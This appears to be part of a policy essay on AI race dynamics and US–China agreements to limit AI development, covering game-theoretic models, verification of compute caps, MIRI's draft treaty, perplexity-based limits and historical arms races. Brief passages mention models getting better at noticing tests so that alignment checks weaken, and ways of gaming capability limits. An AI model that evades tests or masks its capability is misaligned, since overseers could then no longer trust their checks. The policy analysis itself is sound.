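Governments and companies can also race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, using the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's capability is random and lies between 0 and μ, so a higher μ makes capability matter more relative to safety in deciding who wins. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds another team's success. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

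Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of disaster of ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

as long as this is no more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with enmity and with the number of teams.

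Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 19% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 67% |

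Information about capabilities usually raises the risk because teams can see when skipping precautions would improve their chances. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the safety level of the leading team equals its lead divided by the enmity e, so a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. But when enmity and μ are both low, making all capabilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

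It is unclear how faster research would change this model's predictions. Skipping tests to save a month would yield more progress, which strengthens the incentive to cut corners, but existing leads would also grow, which could weaken it. The result about information depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, so no team in the model can slow down, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they do not.

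### When governments disagree about the danger

RAND's model gives both countries the same estimate of the risk, but experts disagree widely about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. It also finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety are the least concerned. Two governments that listened to different experts could easily believe they faced different payoffs from racing and restraint.

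In the example with b = 4 and l = 2, suppose A thinks d is 5 and B thinks it is 3. B will race whatever A does, because 3 is less than the prize of 4. A would have preferred mutual restraint, but if it knows what B believes, it races too, because 5 is less than b + l, so the outcome is the same as if A shared B's estimate. If A thought d was 7, it would hold back alone and B would take the prize. Mutual restraint is stable only if both governments put d above 4, so it depends on the less worried government.

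Even two worried governments may race if neither knows that the other is worried. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues want the United States and China to share information about the risks, so that each knows what the other believes. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how such beliefs affect a race between two firms, each of which suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops racing. When trust is low, every equilibrium leads to disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. When it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

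Governments may also agree on the probability of a catastrophe but disagree about how much it matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a worked example in which each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. After development costs, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and mutual racing only 1.0, but racing alone is worth 3.2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma despite the 40% risk. If control is worth 1 instead of 4 and nothing else changes, mutual restraint is worth 1.15 and racing alone only 0.8, and pausing is the better choice whatever the other country does. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of these two values.

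Roussel and colleagues measure the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Suppose two states are level, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. Under their formulas, both states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and above that both pause. If they are less sure that superintelligence is possible, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which had more than 30,000 signatories, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. These show that concern has spread, but not that any government values safety above winning.

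### Perception and domestic politics

Leaders may also misjudge who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities like planes or missiles, and that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, neither will readily accept less than 70% of the benefits, and no division can give both that much.

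People under competitive pressure may not weigh risk as the models assume, either. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game lasting at least five rounds. Each round, a player advanced 1 step by choosing safe development or 1.5 steps by choosing unsafe development. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players chose the unsafe option no less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

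Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who fell behind chose it more than those who were ahead. These patterns come from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment cannot show how governments would treat a danger they share. Still, it suggests that a narrow gap or a rival's reckless move could start a race even if estimates of d stayed the same.

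The people who decide for a country may not receive the same payoffs as the country. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face elections every four years, which gives short-term decisions extra weight. Suppose b = 4 and d = 6, but a president expects half of the damage to come after leaving office and ignores that half. The president then acts as if d were 3 and prefers to race. Personal motives can also favor racing. One commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age, which would make winning worth far more to that leader than to the country. Public opinion could favor restraint. According to the post, 63% of Americans said in a February 2026 Pew poll that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly.

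### More than two players

Adding players to Conitzer's additive game creates a prisoner's dilemma over a wider range of d. Each player still gains 1 − d by racing, but if all n players race, each gets 1 − nd. Mutual racing is therefore worse than mutual restraint once d exceeds 1/n. With five players, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when d is between 1/5 and 1, compared with between 1/2 and 1 for two players.

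Economic models of competing companies give similar results. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what a common rule on pace could achieve. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rule that set the pace for all three in their joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one company slows to that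 pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. The 75% figure is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of including everyone than of the actual danger. Similarly, an agreement between Washington and Beijing could lose much of its effect if a capable third country stayed outside.

### Repeated play

Real rivals can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

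When the risk of disaster is low, the firms always race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In pacing, the leader pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up, and once the firms are level, they advance together as fast as safety knowledge allows. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Faster progress in safety favours pacing, but the firms may still race if the risk is low enough, even when safety research can almost keep up with a full-speed race.

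Repeated interaction encourages restraint only if countries have time to respond to cheating. In RAND's many-round model, two countries can agree to stay cautious until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. This works well when AGI is probably many rounds away, because a country that cheats gives up many rounds of benefits from mutual caution. If AGI could arrive in the next round, the cheating country might win before its rival could punish it.

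Information therefore has a different effect here from the one Armstrong and colleagues found. Their teams could use it only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, while rivals here can use it to detect a breach and respond. But more transparency is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is irreversible, faster detection can at first make firms less willing to stop, because each would rather wait for the other to stop first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough.

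In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace if each can hide new capabilities before deploying them. The longer a firm can hide them, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts.

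## Whether a deal can be negotiated and checked in time

A government that holds back must be able to catch a cheating rival before the rival gains much, and faster AI research leaves less time to do so. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) find that past agreements were feasible when the rules were clear, states could comply and verify that others did, and few parties were necessary. They also find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, which few governments would say of AI. An AI deal could start with only the United States and China, but clear rules and reliable checks will be harder to achieve because the same chips can serve customers, train models or run automated researchers.

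### What inspectors could check

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart consider how each country could check that the other was keeping to a limit on AI training. They start with chips, because large training runs depend on them and only a few companies make them. If allowed to enter declared data centres, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed, all with existing technology.

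Chips could also show their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in a chip's replies would show roughly where it was. This would reveal less about a data centre than a visit would. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on this method.

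Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to find, and a state could split a prohibited training run among several of them, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, though smuggling or an inaccurate initial count would leave some chips untracked.

Inspectors who know where the chips are must also find out what the chips are being used for. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre records every job. Inspectors re-run some of the jobs in a facility that both countries trust, check that the results match the records, and work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a prohibited run.

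Verifying a limit on training compute can require very complete records. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs up to about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so 10,000 of them could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, inspectors have to account for about 96% of that capacity. With 100,000 chips, they have to account for 99.6%. Real training runs use only part of a chip's capacity, which makes the task somewhat easier.

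Power use is a weaker clue, because a cheating state could disguise one kind of work as another. Inspectors could interpret power use more reliably if they briefly saw the code and learned the power pattern of each known job.

Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to restrict the connections between chips. Inspectors might let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. The group could still send text to users but could not exchange the much larger updates that training across many groups requires. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. However, automated researchers do much of their work by reading and writing text, so this restriction would limit their training experiments more than it would limit how many of them could run.

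A more ambitious method attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the job the data centre had declared, and its casing could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

Each country may also want to test the other's models. Secure hardware could run only code that both sides had approved, and confirm that the model being tested was the one in use. But the tests themselves still measure many important properties poorly.

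Finally, inspectors can interview research staff and protect whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart expect these methods to work well, and they can reveal almost any kind of breach, including one that involves no unusual use of chips. But as AI systems take over the research, fewer people will know enough to report a breach. Developers could train the AI systems to refuse work that breaks an agreement. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. AI inspectors would face the problems of trust that Forethought's proposals raise.

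The pace of research is harder to inspect than the chips. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment to protect details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A rival government's inspectors would probably get less access than METR did, and anything they learned could help their own country's developers.

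Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even very soon, if they had the political will. Most of the technical methods need years of development, but physical access can often replace them. A deal made soon would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one made later. The United States and the Soviet Union could avoid some of this intrusion because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, each relied on its own intelligence to verify the SALT agreements and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But satellites cannot show which jobs a data centre's chips are running.

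### MIRI's draft treaty

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, combined many of these checks in the draft treaty it published in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* sets out its limits on training:

- Any training run above 10^24 FLOP is illegal.
- Post-training, which means further training of an existing model, is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.
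- Developers must report any run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it. The treaty's technical body can pause the run if the results look dangerous.

These limits are far below current practice. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, beginning with GPT-4. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text, counts all further training of existing models as post-training, so developers could not start large new runs from today's models.

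Under MIRI's draft, both countries would also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Even at full speed, they would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so the owner of a single unmonitored cluster could not quickly break the main limit. Inspectors would monitor the factories that make AI chips, and any factory they could not monitor would have to close.

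MIRI warns that these measures would weaken over time, because better algorithms and hardware "lower the bar to train a potentially lethal AI". The draft would therefore also ban some research and require the technical body's review for other research. The restricted areas include more efficient chips, training spread over many sites, and methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI. Developers could still work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. These restrictions would probably cover much of the automated research now under way at Anthropic and OpenAI.

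This part of the draft is also the hardest to enforce. A new algorithm takes up almost no space, and its inventors might test it on a small cluster that nobody monitors. MIRI's precedents include a 1946 American law that made nuclear-weapons research secret from the moment of its creation, and a centre that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work. But those scientists needed rare materials to build a bomb, whereas AI researchers need only chips already in wide use.

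Either country might also be able to obstruct inspections. In MIRI's draft, short-notice inspections need unanimous approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China, so on its face a suspected country could veto an inspection of its own sites. MIRI's draft partly compensates for this by having each country keep watch with its own intelligence services, and by allowing sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft* has a 15-member council that decides by majority vote, which would make inspections harder to block but would not be easy for either country to accept.

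### How better software erodes a compute cap

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would let developers get more from each permitted run.

Suppose software efficiency triples every year at today's pace. If research then ran ten times as fast for a year, efficiency would triple ten times, a gain of 3^10, or about 59,000. The current estimate is higher. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time of training efficiency at about 4.5 months, so if research runs at m times today's pace, efficiency grows in a year by a factor of

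2^(12m/4.5)

This gives about 6.3 at today's pace and about 107 million at ten times that pace. The table's last column shows how much compute a developer would need today to match a 10^24 FLOP run done one year later.

| Software progress | Growth in efficiency in one year | Equivalent of 10^24 FLOP a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Triples yearly, today's pace | 3 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Triples yearly, ten times the pace | 59,000 | 6 × 10^28 |
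| Doubles every 4.5 months, today's pace | 6.3 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Doubles every 4.5 months, ten times the pace | 107 million | 10^32 |

The largest of these figures is not a forecast, because progress will eventually run into physical limits and nobody has measured efficiency gains near that range. Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones. According to Chan and colleagues, one example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Efficiency might therefore grow more slowly under a low cap than it does now.

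But a cap could fail long before efficiency grew a million-fold. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could match such a model after at most a hundredfold gain in efficiency. A hundredfold gain would take about two and a half years at today's pace, or three months at ten times that pace. In Chan and colleagues' model, where progress accelerates gradually, it would take about 16 months after full automation.

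The two governments would have to halve the cap every 4.5 months to keep the permitted level of capability constant, or every two weeks if efficiency grew at ten times today's pace. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the council approves it. At the faster pace, efficiency would grow more than fourfold in those 30 days.

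The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. Sixteen H100s running at full speed for a year perform about 5 × 10^23 operations. After a 200-fold gain in efficiency, those operations would achieve as much as 10^26 do today, so one university laboratory could train the equivalent of a 2026 frontier model. Inspectors would then have to monitor many more clusters, including much smaller ones.

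### Whether a cap would also slow research

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a limit on compute should also slow the progress that weakens the limit. How much it slows that progress depends on how large their experiments need to be. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier, but they can already make some predictions from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think they could learn to make better predictions.

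A cap on individual training runs might do little to slow research and could even make some of it easier. In 30 days, the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could complete about 25 runs of 10^24 FLOP or 2,500 runs of 10^22. If no developer may exceed the cap, researchers can test each idea at the largest permitted size and no longer have to guess how their results will apply to larger models. A cap on the size of each run therefore also needs the reporting rules and research limits that MIRI proposes.

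A limit on the total number of chips available for AI research would have a much stronger effect, because automated researchers need chips to run. In Chan and colleagues' equation, the rate of software progress is proportional to E^λ, where E is the amount of research labour. If a treaty cut the compute available to automated researchers to a tenth, E would also fall to a tenth. With their average value of 1.40 for λ, software progress would slow by a factor of

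10^1.40 ≈ 25

The acceleration that takes 17 months in their model would then take about 35 years. The true effect is probably smaller, because a λ above 1 implies that doubling the workforce more than doubles its output, which is hard to believe for a workforce of millions. If λ is 0.5, the same cut slows progress about threefold. The cut would not change r, so if r is above 1, progress would still accelerate, but from a slower initial pace.

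A treaty would slow recursive AI research most if it restricted how developers used all their chips, not just the size of the models they could train. The broader restriction would be harder to check.

### How long treaties take

Formal talks on major arms control and environmental treaties have usually taken years. The last column shows how much software efficiency would grow in the same time at today's pace.

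| Agreement | Formal talks to signing | Duration | Growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1958–1963 | 4 years 9 months | 6,500-fold |
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1969–1972 | 2 years 6 months | 100-fold |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1981–1987 | 6 years | 66,000-fold |
| START I | 1982–1991 | 9 years | 17 million-fold |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1986–1987 | 9 months | 4-fold |
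| Paris Agreement on climate change | 2011–2015 | 4 years | 1,600-fold |

Only the Montreal Protocol took less time to negotiate than the 17 months between full automation and a tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' model. Its negotiators built on a framework convention that had taken three years to agree. The START talks stopped and restarted several times, so their length partly reflects bad relations between the US and Soviet governments.

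A signed treaty still has to take effect and be carried out. START I came into force three years after it was signed. *A Tentative Draft* gives countries 120 days to move their chips into monitored facilities. If talks began at full automation, went as quickly as those in Montreal, and led to a treaty that took effect at once, chip consolidation would finish in month 13. In Chan and colleagues' model, AI would be progressing about three times as fast as today by then.

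Governments could start negotiating before AI research is fully automated. If full automation arrived in March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, progress would reach ten times today's pace around August 2029. Talks that began in January 2027 would have about 31 months before then. That is slightly longer than the SALT I negotiations took, but the SALT I negotiators did not have to set up inspections. Anthropic notes that earlier verification regimes took decades to build, because states needed both the infrastructure and the trust.

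A less formal agreement could be quicker to reach. Lamberth and Scharre find that the legal status of an arms control agreement seems to make little difference to its success. The United States and China could announce matching limits and let each side's intelligence services watch for violations while negotiators worked on a treaty. Preparation also shortens the final negotiations. After nearly five years of talks on a nuclear test ban, negotiators in Moscow agreed on the text in ten days in July 1963.

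### Agreeing before the limits are needed

The two governments could negotiate limits now that would take effect only when an agreed event occurs, so neither would have to slow down immediately. Chan and colleagues recommend making preparations in advance and activating them as evidence emerges, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

MIRI's suggested path to its treaty could lay the groundwork for a deal. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking the chips within their borders. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits and test the inspections together only after taking these steps. Many of the steps would be useful even if the two governments never signed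 the treaty.

The trigger could be a set share of AI research done without close human supervision, or a set rate of improvement in algorithms. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report both to governments. But a company might classify its work to stay below the threshold, and governments have little independent data for correcting that classification.

A trigger based on pace also has to go off early. In Chan and colleagues' model, progress reaches twice today's pace about nine and a half months after full automation, and ten times less than eight months later. If the two countries waited for the doubling before they began moving chips into monitored facilities, they would finish with fewer than four months left before the tenfold pace. They would do better to count and move the chips beforehand, so that the trigger would only start the limits.

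They would also need to agree on how to measure the pace. METR's estimates for Anthropic range from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the pace. Under a loosely worded treaty, one government could declare that the trigger had been met while the other denied it.

If both governments must agree that the trigger has been met before limits apply, the one that is ahead can delay the limits just as its lead is growing. Automatic limits would avoid this delay but might stop useful research because of a measurement error. Neither arrangement removes the commitment problem, because the leader might still refuse to comply. Inspectors and cameras already in place would at least make a refusal obvious.

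### Ending or leaving the agreement

A government may hesitate to accept limits if it cannot see how they will end. Finke surveyed eight sets of international agreements, including nuclear, biological and environmental treaties. None set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Instead, they mostly deal with what happens if one state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim.

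For AI, Finke suggests raising the compute cap in stages as the risks fall. However, a condition based on the actual danger is usually hard to verify. For example, the parties might ask a council of experts whether AI development had become safe enough to resume, but governments might disagree with the council about which risks mattered or how much risk to accept. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether the risks have fallen. Developers who expected the limits to expire could also spend the last months preparing to accelerate.

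Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits would apply for a fixed period while a new international organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. But governments would have to tighten a compute cap regularly during that period to keep it as restrictive as it was at the start.

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so signatories could resume development before the outsider overtook them. Most of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites have longer notice periods.

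MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the other parties would try to ensure that the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A long notice period protects them from a signatory that wants to race, but in Finke's scenario it would leave all the signatories bound for eight months after the outsider had finished its data centre. Governments might prefer MIRI's terms if they worry mainly about each other, and Finke's if they worry about a third country.

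Withdrawal can also lead to disputes over whether a country has really left. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

### The dispute over perplexity

If compute is an unreliable measure of what AI can do, a treaty might limit some more direct measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, would base the proposed common limits partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. For each token in a passage it has not seen before, a model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens, the average loss is

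L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. A model that predicts better has a lower loss and lower perplexity.

Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress of this kind. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. Models may then also be better at noticing tests, and current alignment checks may work less well. The milestone for passing a limit might be a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step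 up.

A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a compute cap, because an algorithm that lets developers train a stronger base model with the same compute usually lowers the model's perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but is not sure it is the right measure for pacing.

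However, pretraining loss does not measure progress made after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of overall capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan, in a reply published for Anthropic on 4 December 2026, gives this as a reason to expect that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the time under the limit to find better training methods, then advance quickly once it rose.

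Comparing companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 2,000, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Inspectors could remove this difference by testing every model on the same unseen text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

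A developer could still try to manipulate the score. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could appear weaker than it was. They think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing but worse than other ways of pacing AI, and would include it only alongside other measures. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss can go.

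For recursive AI research, Lorica would pay at least as much attention to how much of the development work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. A treaty could combine these measures with limits on loss, compute and reinforcement learning, making it harder for a developer to evade one limit without hitting another. But the two governments would have to negotiate each added measure and inspect for compliance with it.

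Any of these yardsticks also has to cover unreleased models. The charts in Kaplan's reply end with three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Anthropic chose to publish those results, but if a developer hid such a model, inspectors would have to find it through the developer's staff or the chips that trained it.

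## New weapons that intensified competition, 1906 to 1972

A capability shock is a sudden, visible jump in what a technology can do, which changes how states judge their security. New kinds of battleship, bomb and missile caused four such shocks between 1906 and 1972. Each time somebody proposed limits, the proposal failed, and both sides built more weapons.

### HMS Dreadnought

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns where most of its predecessors had four, and with steam turbines that made it about three knots faster. It outclassed every battleship afloat, including the dozens that gave Britain its lead at sea. Germany had been building a large fleet since 1898 and could now compete in a class of ship that Britain had only just begun to build. The United States and Japan were already planning similar ships, so Britain probably could not have delayed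 the change for long.

The British government cut its naval building programme in 1906 and offered to cut further if the Hague peace conference of 1907 agreed on limits. Germany refused to discuss limits there, and in 1908 it raised its programme to four large ships a year. British ministers then began to fear that German shipyards were secretly working ahead of the published schedule, and Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts under its 1909 programme. By 1912 Germany had finished far fewer dreadnoughts than the Admiralty had warned it would.

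Britain and Germany negotiated on and off from 1909 to 1912. Germany offered to build more slowly if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. Britain wanted fewer German ships but would not make a promise that left France exposed. When the British war minister, Lord Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, the Germans were willing to delay some of the battleships in their new naval bill but not to drop it. Britain would pledge only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, next proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start building a large warship. Germany refused, since a freeze would have preserved Britain's lead.

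By August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with lighter armour), and Germany had 17. Germany had already begun to put its army first, so the naval race was easing without a treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty came only in 1922, after Germany had lost its fleet. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) mentions it as an early attempt to limit arms in peacetime.

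Historians disagree about how much the German fleet drove British naval building. Arthur Marder's standard history treats it as the main reason, while Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert later gave more weight to cost and to the French and Russian navies. If they are right, a deal with Germany would have removed only part of Britain's reason to build.

Owning more dreadnoughts did not help Britain design the next one faster, whereas a lead in AI research might speed up further research. Each dreadnought took about two years to build, in shipyards that foreign officers could watch. Germany could see that it had fallen behind and spend its money on something else.

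### The atomic bomb and the Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, drew up a plan for giving up that monopoly. The committee's technical advisers, led by David Lilienthal, included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries would keep only safer work, such as medical research. Inspectors would not have to work out why a country was making bomb material, because no country could lawfully make it for any purpose. The equivalent for AI would be an international body that ran every data centre capable of hosting large numbers of automated researchers.

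The Acheson–Lilienthal plan left out punishments because its drafters did not want to imply mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Energy Department history. Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, with no Security Council veto. With a veto, a permanent member that cheated could block its own punishment. But the Soviet Union saw the veto as protection, because it could expect to lose most votes to the United States and its allies.

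Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their existing bombs within three months, and only the United States had any.

The two plans put the concessions in opposite orders. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme, Baruch would have reduced the American arsenal in stages as international control grew, while the Soviet Union wanted abolition before the authority existed. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to outsiders while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Even after the last stage of Baruch's plan, American scientists would have known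 how to make a bomb.

The Soviet position on inspection softened in late 1946. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Soviet leaders that their country appeared to oppose any checking, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, but the Soviet Union could still have vetoed punishments. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted its report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* report (Kihss 1946, *1946*). The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

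Some accounts put much of the blame on the Americans. Another Wilson Center publication, on Oppenheimer, argues that Baruch's delegation added conditions the Soviet Union found unacceptable. Los Alamos National Laboratory attributes the tougher American position to Truman, who refused any agreement that would eliminate American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

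But gentler terms probably would not have been enough. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks. Each leader's unwillingness to give up the bomb also made the other's more reasonable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

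A narrower agreement might have had a better chance. In 1947 the Soviet Union made a proposal that a former adviser to the French delegation compares, in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it also failed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, when the United States had about 170.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test set off a secret debate in Washington about whether to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to start fusion in forms of hydrogen. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. Nobody yet knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. The commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years,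 but they all hoped the world could avoid developing it.

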